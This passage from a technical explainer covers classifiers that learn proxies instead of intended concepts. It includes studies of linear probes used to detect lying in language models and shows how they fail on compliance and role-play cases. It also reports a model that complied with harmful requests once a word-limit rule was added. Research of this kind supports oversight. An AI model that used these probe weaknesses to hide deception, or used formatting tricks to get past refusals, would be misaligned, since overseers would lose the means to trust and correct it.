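The preference may also be for the proxy. If training in the two-weight example starts from (0, 0), both weights grow equally and the model reaches (1, 1). It then gives a boat on a trailer a probability of exactly 50%. If the water signal is three times as strong, so that *s* is +3 or −3, the weight on water grows three times as fast and multiplies a number three times as large. Water then contributes nine times as much to the score as the boat does, and the model gets the boat on the trailer wrong. Nam and colleagues found that deep networks similarly relied on the proxy when it was easier to learn.

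Nor are the preferences stable. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. In the training data, every sequence satisfied both of two rules or neither:

- The sequence has as many opening as closing brackets.
- The brackets are also properly nested, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

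All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary held-out sequences. When tested on 1,000 sequences with equal counts but improper nesting, some models consistently followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Models with one layer never learned nesting. Weight decay, which is supposed to favour simple rules, made counting more likely in models with one or three layers and nesting more likely in models with two. The simpler rule therefore depended on the network.

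On the conflicting sequences, a third group of models answered according to the first bracket alone. That rule gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid sequences in the ordinary data, so the models could not have been relying on it there, and no one could have found it by studying their ordinary outputs. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

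The same experiments also suggest a limit to the argument from the two-weight example, which concerns losses, gradients and influence. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow by examining its attention patterns on ordinary sequences alone. These patterns show how strongly the model draws on each part of the input. Internal measurements can therefore contain information that the outputs lack. However, to establish the link between attention patterns and rules, the researchers first had to test many models on the conflicting sequences.

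Even with fixed settings, which rule a model learns is a matter of probability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained language models to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule based on word order. The researchers varied how many of the other training sentences encouraged the correct rule. When 10% did, the 80 runs split between models that scored about 0% on sentences where the two rules give different answers and models that scored 80% to 100%. Raising the share made the correct rule more likely, but some runs learned the simpler one even at 100%.

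Results like these could supply a useful starting probability. If 76 of 80 runs with the same data and settings had learned the intended rule, a developer could reasonably begin at 95% for the next run. A clean result from an inspection that misses a proxy 60% of the time would raise this to 97%. But the 95% comes from testing the earlier models on conflicting examples, and a developer who has those examples can test the new model on them too.

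### When a visible proxy goes unused

The opposite mistake is to see a proxy in the examples and conclude that the model relies on it. In the two-weight example, water predicts the label in every training picture, but the model with weights (2, 0) ignores it. A developer who rejected that model after noticing the water would be rejecting the one that learned the intended concept.

The data don't determine which rule a model learns. This underspecification makes this mistake possible, and it also makes a clean inspection weak evidence. The BERT models in D'Amour and colleagues' study were trained on the same text, with the same links between occupations and gender, but some used those links much less than others. A proxy can also do little harm because it is harder to learn than the concept.

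Whether a classifier relies on a proxy can depend on the category, and can vary between classifiers trained on the same photographs. Păduraru and colleagues studied a classifier trained on celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being a woman. For the category "blond", their method identified no proxy, and they report that feminine features didn't push the classifier towards either answer. For "not blond", however, the method identified "man" as one of the concepts the classifier had linked to the category. Other networks trained on these photographs relied on gender heavily enough to misclassify many blond men. Someone looking through the photographs would see the same imbalance whichever of these classifiers they were checking.

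## What has happened with probes that read a language model's internal states?

Developers hope that probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, will detect things the model's output doesn't reveal, such as whether it is lying. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour among the goals of research into the mechanisms inside neural networks. But it cautions that probes detect correlations in the activations, not causes. A probe learns from labelled examples like any other classifier, so it can also learn a proxy.

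### Training a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. To train a linear probe, a developer runs the model on labelled examples, records the activations at one layer, and fits a logistic regression to them:

score = *v* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *v* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an example lies along it. Some researchers skip the fitting and use the difference between the average activations of the two groups as *v*. The language model stays unchanged, and running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

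Many developers use contrasting prompts to produce the examples of lies that a lie detector needs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe. The developer writes two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. After each, she inserts the same statement, for example about the size of the blue whale, as if the model had written it. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction came before the statement. The developer leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply check whether the statement is true.

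The statement is the same in both cases, so its content can't serve as a proxy. But the instruction may change more than the intent to deceive. A model told to play a deceptive person may become more likely to make things up in general, and a true statement would disobey the instruction. Fabrication and disobedience could then predict the label as well as deception does. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe trained on the standard pair of instructions and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

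### Two perfect probes that disagree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret, either 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the secret from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. The labels can't determine whether the probe learns the true answer or the rewarded answer, because the two are always the same with allies and differ only with rivals.

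On the rival conversations, the probe's AUC for the truth averaged 0.006 across three training runs of Google's Gemma-2-9B. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the truth, though perhaps only as a copy of the number in the prompt. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including rivals.

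In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. The probes differed only in the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) in their training examples. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Reading the ally conversations would not have shown which probe to trust. This is a practical case of the problem in the two-weight example, where models with identical losses follow different rules.

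### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on language models that were playing a part. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther, five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs are wrong. For example, the Ptolemaic astronomer had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year.

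Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once in character and once as an ordinary helpful assistant. A language model filtered out unclear pairs, and the first author then checked the rest by hand. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses.

The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing, because users see the same false content either way. But Natarajan and colleagues argue that AI developers would prefer probes that separate worrying deception from harmless role-play. A probe that ignores false claims from a model playing a flat-earther may therefore be doing what its developers intended.

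On the models' original responses, most of the earlier probes did well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting which prompt came before the answer. To remove this proxy, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt. The AUCs of several probes then fell below 0.5, meaning those probes tended to score the false answers as more truthful than the true ones.

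### Three tests where truth and a proxy conflict

To find out what the probes had learned instead, the researchers built three test sets made up entirely of proxy-conflicting examples. Each set turns truth against a different suspected proxy:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually give true answers a higher probability than false ones. In this test, the model sees a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer, and most of the answers so far have been wrong. A false answer to the next question is then more likely than a true one.
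- **The character's belief.** The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
- **Compliance with instructions.** The model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B and describes each probe by its training data. It has nine earlier rows because the researchers also adapted one of the eight probes to a chat format.

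| Training data | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
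| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

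Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests on Llama, and all but one scored below 0.5 on compliance. A probe that merely failed to recognise wrong sums would score about 0.5, but a score of 0.032 means that the probe almost always rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. Likelihood can't fully explain the low scores, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored perfectly on the likelihood test but only 0.141 on compliance. The compliance test doesn't depend on how one defines lying in character.

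Unnatural text alone doesn't explain why scores dropped after the character's prompt. Inserting the true answer there does make the conversation unnatural, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist would not normally give it. To test whether this caused the drop, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false one is out of place. Seven of the nine earlier versions did better there than after the character's prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

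### Adding disobedient answers to the training data

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data designed to break the link between truth and compliance. It uses simple facts about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements. Some of the statements are negated, so that the word "not" can't predict the label. In a third of the examples, the prompt orders the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as "no" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "yes" and "no" as replies and label the correct one honest. The model gave more than 99% of the probability to the wrong, obedient reply, so likelihood conflicts with truth in these examples too.

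Comparing versions of the probe supports this explanation. Reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's reply, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised the AUC on the characters' responses from 0.628 to 0.900, but the compliance score stayed low, at 0.164. Only adding the disobedient answers raised it to 1.000. A version without the chemical elements did equally well, so the extra subject matter wasn't responsible.

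The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers designed the training data around the same proxies that the tests measure. The results on the 15 characters are better evidence, because the training data did not include those characters. The probe's average score was at least 0.900 on all three models, but it did worse on fictional characters. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books when both answers followed the wizard's prompt. The researchers suggest that models may mix facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

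A result on Gemma 4 shows the limits of testing for suspected proxies. The "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests and 1.000 on the characters' responses after their own prompts, but only 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt. Something other than the three suspected proxies must have caused the low score. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that many more proxies remain to be found, including some that could affect their own probe. They tested only single exchanges, although models often drift into a character over a long conversation, and they tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

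### Different kinds of deception

A probe can also fail because "deception" covers several things. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

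The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose.

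Two further checks suggest that part of the gain is real. The probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds, although it was among the top three for only eight. Some of the specialised probes therefore seem to detect deception in general more than the specific kind they were matched to.

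Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive and not the content of a statement. The dominance of the instructions fits that conclusion, but it would also fit probes that detect obedience or a style of role-play, since the instructions change those too. In one of their examples, a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, even by leaving out or playing down information, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive. The researchers suggest that it may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which resembles the compliance proxy.

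### A probe that never saw the concept

High accuracy on held-out examples doesn't rule out such proxies. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) measured how accurate a probe can be without learning its concept at all. The study used an image network, ResNet50, but its linear probes were the same type as those used on language models. For each of 148 kinds of object, it trained a standard probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without.

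They then built a deliberately misaligned probe for comparison, in three steps:

1. Run the standard horse probe on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
2. Train a new probe to separate these 50 mistakes, labelled "horse", from ordinary pictures without horses.
3. Test both probes on the same held-out pictures, half of which really do contain horses.

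The comparison probes were trained without any pictures of their object, yet they averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The similarity between the standard probes for a sink and a toilet, which often appear together, was only 0.44.

Backgrounds may not account for all of the 74%. A cow that the standard probe mistakes for a horse has four legs and a similar outline, so the comparison probe may have learned some features that belong to horses. To test the effect of backgrounds directly, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test picture with a random one and left the object in place. The standard probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, while probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Most of the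 standard probes' loss therefore probably came from relying on the background, though part of it may have come from the pasted pictures looking unnatural.

The standard probes classified every training picture correctly for all 148 objects, so training accuracy could not reveal the problem. The pictures that best matched a probe's direction gave only an overview of what it responded to, such as streets and buildings as well as cars, and the researchers found them less effective at exposing proxies than other methods. Maps of the important regions in each picture showed that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners, possibly to detect sky, which was not easy to see with the other visual methods.

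### Finding bad labels and a stray full stop

Reading examples has worked better for finding faults in a probe's training data than for confirming what the probe learned. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes built from sparse autoencoder features on 113 datasets. The feature-based probes had no consistent advantage, but the researchers found problems in the data through two of the features.

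One feature responded to ungrammatical text. The researchers used it on CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and read the sentences labelled grammatical that the feature flagged as ungrammatical. Several were plainly mislabelled, such as "He will can go". An ordinary logistic regression probe found similar labelling errors, including "In front of them happen". To estimate how common such errors were, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them.

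That estimate is probably too high. The same list of supposed errors includes "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English. The language models also rejected it, so they and the feature may both have misclassified rare word order as bad grammar. This weakens the feature's one advantage over logistic regression, its higher accuracy on sentences where the language models disagreed with the original label.

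The other feature separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space. This mattered because the probes read only the activations at the last token. A language model had automatically described the feature as "statistical or numerical data and measurements", which would not have led anyone to the problem.

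When the researchers ran the ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens from a large collection of unrelated text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation, which again revealed the same proxy. Using unrelated text was important because the highest-scoring examples from the original data would have been ChatGPT texts ending in full stops, which a reader could easily take as a sign that the probe recognised ChatGPT's writing.

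### From a probe back to the training data

Probes can also help find the training examples behind a language model's behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies this to preference training, where each example has a prompt, an accepted reply and a rejected reply, and the model learns to favour replies like the accepted one.

The study examined OLMo 2 7B, an open language model that became less safe during preference training. The model still refused plain harmful requests, but often complied if the request came with a formatting rule such as "no more than 50 words". In one example, adding the rule to a request to spread false information about a competitor raised compliance from 0% to 95%.

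The method represents both the behaviour and the training examples as directions in the activations of the model from before preference training:

1. Find prompts where the model refused before preference training and complied after it. Goodfire used 150.
2. For each prompt, subtract the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful reply. The mean of these differences is the probe.
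3. For each training example, subtract the average activations for the rejected reply from those for the accepted one.
4. Rank the training examples by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe.

The five highest-ranked examples all had prompts asking for explicit or demeaning content, such as a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In each, the accepted reply complied and the rejected one refused. The five lowest-ranked examples had the refusal as the accepted reply. Some examples in the data therefore encouraged the behaviour, while others discouraged it.

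Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 examples reduced harmful replies by 63% on 120 test prompts that were not used to build the probe. Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in those examples instead reduced harmful replies by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. The replies in the dataset came from 20 language models, and removing all examples that involved the four worst models reduced harmful replies by 84%. Removing the top 30,000 examples and swapping their replies both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

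When the researchers removed 30,000 examples, using the probe's ranking to choose them reduced the behaviour more than using gradients or a language model that scored each reply's toxicity. When they removed the smallest number of examples, the other two methods worked better. Once the probe was built, using it to rank the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model.

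These retraining results are strong evidence that the top examples contributed to the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the model learned from them. The top five show compliance with offensive requests in general, and reading them doesn't explain why the model complied only when a formatting rule was present. The method also had to start from prompts that already triggered the behaviour.

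Goodfire also tried a search that doesn't start from a known behaviour. It compared random test prompts with random training examples and grouped those with similar differences in activations. Some groups showed that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests, while others reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Goodfire does not claim that this search alone would have found the role of the formatting rule.

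## Which further tests separate the concept from the proxy?

A developer who notices water in every low-loss boat picture may suspect that the classifier relies on water. If it does, it should fail on boats without water, and its output should change if she edits the water out. She can test the first prediction by collecting examples where the concept and the proxy disagree, as in the lie-detector test sets, and the second by editing inputs, as in the spurious-score test with a hospital tag. Other methods help when she doesn't suspect a particular proxy or her data contain no examples where the two disagree.

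### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Conflicting examples are usually rare, so overall accuracy can hide failures on them. The remedy is to divide the test set by label and by proxy and compute accuracy for each group separately. The lowest figure is the worst-group accuracy. In this made-up example, a boat classifier is 95% accurate overall:

| Test pictures | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
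| Boat, water | 480 | 474 | 98.8% |
| No boat, no water | 470 | 464 | 98.7% |
| No boat, water | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Boat, no water | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier gets only 12 of the 50 conflicting pictures right, and its worst-group accuracy is 15%.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports similar gaps in real networks. Test accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. For celebrities' hair colour, it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. On the training data, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate even on their worst group.

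A low score on a rare group doesn't prove that the proxy caused the errors, because the group can also be hard for other reasons. For instance, boats on trailers may be half hidden under covers. If a model trained with equal numbers of all four groups does much better on these boats, difficulty alone can't explain the first model's low score.

Small groups also make the measure imprecise. With 3 of 20 pictures correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. With two examples, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several repair methods using validation sets with two examples per minority group, and concluded that these were too few to choose between models reliably.

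Most importantly, someone has to name the proxy and label the test examples for it. Results split only by whether an image shows water can't reveal that the classifier relies on jetties. Testing more proxies quickly becomes impractical, since five yes-or-no proxies and two labels already make 64 groups.

### Testing patterns that a language model proposes

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for suspects in text, then test whether a model uses them. Their main task is natural language inference, here with three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Starting from 5,000 training pairs from MNLI, a standard collection, the method has four steps:

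1. GPT-4o reads small batches of pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
2. Software merges duplicates, repairs or discards faulty code, and keeps patterns that predict a label both in one part of the data and in a part held back for checking. This and a final ranking reduced 625 candidates to 10.
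3. The model classifies conflicting examples. If negation predicts "contradiction", these are pairs with negation that aren't contradictions. A model that relies on negation should output "contradiction" more often on them than when negation is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the relation. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

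The final step confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. The verdicts were the same for all three random seeds. The table shows four of the patterns. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern predicts its label in the data, and a ratio of 1 means no link. For negation, the ratio of 2.86 means about 53% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others.

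| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability after removal | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share over half their words | Follows | 3.18 | −13.2 points | Used | Used |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Used | Used |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Used | Not confirmed |
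| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same sentence pairs, so the patterns in their data were identical. Three of these patterns affected BERT's predictions but had no confirmed effect on RoBERTa's. A pattern's strength in the data was also a poor guide to whether a model used it, since the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models.

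That last result leaves the models' use of the pattern unproven, but it doesn't show that they ignore it. The pattern was so rare that only 27 edited pairs were available, and the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed on BERT. The three patterns that failed only on RoBERTa also had few edited pairs, 47 to 78 each, compared with 421 for negation.

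The edits were also a stricter test than the conflicting examples. All ten patterns passed the third step on both models, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that RoBERTa used all ten. Pairs that contain a pattern can differ from other pairs in many ways, any of which could cause the wrong answers, and an edit holds more of those differences constant.

On film reviews, the test found no pattern that BERT relied on. The search had found ten strong patterns in each of two review datasets, all words or phrases such as "terrible" and "superb". Only 5 patterns in one dataset and 8 in the other had enough examples to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because reviews express sentiment through words of praise and blame. BERT may still use such words, because a review remains negative when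 an edit replaces "terrible" with another negative phrase, and a model that reads sentiment correctly should give the same answer. The experiment used only one model and one seed.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. In the most successful method, a small model predicts the label from the patterns alone, and training combines its output with the main model's, so the main model benefits less from relearning the patterns. The method also reweights examples according to their label and whether each pattern is present. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the diagnostic set of sentence pairs with complete word overlap, by 12.58 percentage points to 65.0%. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, gained 4.08 points. Guessing gives 50% on HANS, so BERT was still far from having learned the intended concept.

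The whole search cost $9.54 in language model fees, mostly for the edits. It can find only patterns that someone can write as a short rule about the text, which excludes topic, style and tone. It can also miss patterns that are easy to write as rules. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the search found words for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female".

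### When an edit changes more than intended

An edit tests for a proxy only if it doesn't change the intended concept. A person checked 100 of the edited texts that Qwen3-32B had accepted, and the original label was still correct for 94. Most of the errors were subtle, such as weakening "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a pair with no clear relation. The probability of "contradiction" should then fall even for a model that has learned the intended concept perfectly, so these errors inflate the estimate of how much a model relies on negation.

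An edit can also remove several suspected proxies at once. Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed all the confirmed patterns in a text together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. On the online comments, all ten patterns passed the test when patterns were removed together. When each edit removed only one pattern, exclamations no longer passed on BERT.

*RATE* (2024) tests whether rewriting a text to change one property, such as its sentiment, also changes other properties. A language model makes the change and then rewrites the text again to reverse it. If the rewrites changed nothing else, the scores from the model under test should return to their original distribution. They did not, which means the rewriting had also altered things like grammar or tone. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing texts rewritten once with texts rewritten twice,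 so that both include the side effects of rewriting.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compares each edit with a placebo, such as swapping one background for another of the same kind. If the placebo changes the output just as much, the model is reacting to the editing and not to the proxy. Alavi also shows how to allow for faulty edits when estimating a classifier's error on edited inputs. Leaving out margins for sampling error, the bound is

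error on validly edited inputs ≤ ordinary error + (share of predictions that change) / (1 − share of faulty edits)

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary pictures, its prediction changes on 3% of edited ones, and a human check suggests that at most 10% of the edits are faulty. Its error on validly edited pictures is then at most 5% + 3%/0.9, or about 8.3%. This bound assumes that the pictures with valid, accepted edits are typical of the whole set. It covers only the kinds of edit tested, applied one at a time, and does not limit the error in groups where the proxy always conflicts with the label.

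### Retraining on balanced groups

If a classifier fails on conflicting examples, the developer may want to know whether the network never learned the concept or learned it but gave it too little weight. *Deep feature reweighting*, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced, helps to distinguish the two:

1. Train the whole network on all the data in the usual way.
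2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the categories.
3. Train a new last layer on a smaller set in which every group is equally common, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

In the balanced set, water no longer predicts "boat". If retraining the last layer on this set sharply raises accuracy on boats without water, the features must already have contained information about boats that the old last layer underused. If accuracy doesn't rise, the features may lack that information, or the balanced set may be too small to train on.

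The method worked well for toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments into groups using the patterns from their search, then retrained BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The gain was smaller when they instead used the ten single words most strongly linked to the labels, all of them insults. Worst-group accuracy then reached only 64.8% and varied widely between seeds.

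On sentence pairs, retraining BERT's last layer lowered its ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can't correct for syntactic patterns that the network has spread across all three categories.

A classifier with a higher worst-group score can still rely on the proxy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that models remained susceptible to proxies after last-layer retraining on medical data. Balancing the groups for one proxy also doesn't address other proxies, and it requires at least some examples from every group.

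### Looking for proxies in the weights

Păduraru and colleagues developed BEE, the method that linked firemen to the category "fire truck", for datasets that have no conflicting examples. BEE can compare a category's weights directly with phrases because a network such as CLIP gives a picture of a boat and the word "boat" similar lists of numbers.

Păduraru and colleagues set each category's weights to the representation of its name and then train them on the labelled pictures. Training moves the weights towards whatever helps predict the label, including proxies. Software writes captions for the training pictures and extracts phrases from them, and a language model and a dictionary remove those that describe a category. Each remaining phrase gets a score:

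score = similarity to this category's weights − lowest similarity to any category's weights

A phrase scores zero if it is equally close to every category, and high if it is close to "fire truck" and far from some other category. The method then keeps the phrases above the point where the ranked scores level off.

A high score only raises a suspicion, so the researchers tested some of the phrases by generating pictures. The classifier was right on 99.8% of the pictures of a Bernese mountain dog alone. When shrimp and pasta were near the dog, it was right on 10.6% and predicted "American lobster" for 37.2%. The lobster predictions support the suspected link between shrimp and lobster. But about half the pictures got another wrong label, so much of the drop may come from adding any plate of food.

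Ten other networks trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, recognised the peafowl in every generated image that showed it alone, but in only 4.6% to 81.5% of those that showed it with firemen. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the shared training data and not from CLIP.

The method also works on text. In notes from chest examinations, it found a link between the phrase "chest examination" and the label "no finding". The researchers then wrote a sentence saying that the chest examination and the radiograph had both found signs of disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". That error is alarming, but adding the phrase to every note lowered the share of abnormal notes the classifier caught by only 2.2%.

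BEE can find only proxies that appear as phrases in captions or text. A caption is unlikely to mention a scanner's noise pattern or a faint mark in the corner of an X-ray. The filter may also remove a real proxy because it seems related to the category. The scores capture only roughly linear relationships. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours, and testing each new representation then took about two minutes.

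### One edited image, several classifiers

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) describes a test that developers can use when they have a classifier but not its training data. The test, called counterfactual alignment, edits a picture to change one classifier's output and then measures how other classifiers respond to the same edit.

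The edits come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. The method changes the code step by step in the direction that most lowers the classifier's output, usually until the output has fallen by 0.6. Reconstructing the picture from the new code shows what had to change. Other classifiers, each trained to detect a different property, then process the original and edited reconstructions. The relative change is

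(change in the other classifier's output) / (change in the first classifier's output)

Suppose an edit lowers a boat classifier's output from 0.90 to 0.30 and a water classifier's output from 0.80 to 0.50. The relative change is the water classifier's change divided by the boat classifier's, which is −0.30/−0.60, or 0.5. A value near 1 suggests that both classifiers use the same features, and a value near 0 suggests that they don't.

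Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a smile classifier they had biased by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to the smile classifier's output. In the example they show, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the edited face had visibly different eyebrows.

Like the text patterns, correlations between facial features did not reliably show what the classifiers used. The labels "male" and "big nose" often occurred together in the training data, but the two classifiers were not closely aligned. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were weakly correlated, yet edits that made a nose less pointy also tended to affect the smile classifier.

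Cohen and colleagues also tested bird classifiers trained on Waterbirds. With ordinary training, the relative change for a water classifier was 0.35. GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, lowered this to 0.25 and raised the AUC on conflicting pictures from 0.69 to 0.92. The remaining 0.25 is hard to interpret because they trained the water classifier on the same bird photographs, so it may itself respond partly to the birds. The autoencoder also had difficulty changing individual features of these pictures.

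The edit doesn't require naming a proxy first, but the method can measure only properties that have a classifier. If the autoencoder can't redraw a feature, the edits won't reveal that the classifier uses it. Two classifiers may also appear aligned because they share a third proxy. Each picture takes a few seconds, plus the time to run the other classifiers.

### Finding and labelling the examples that matter

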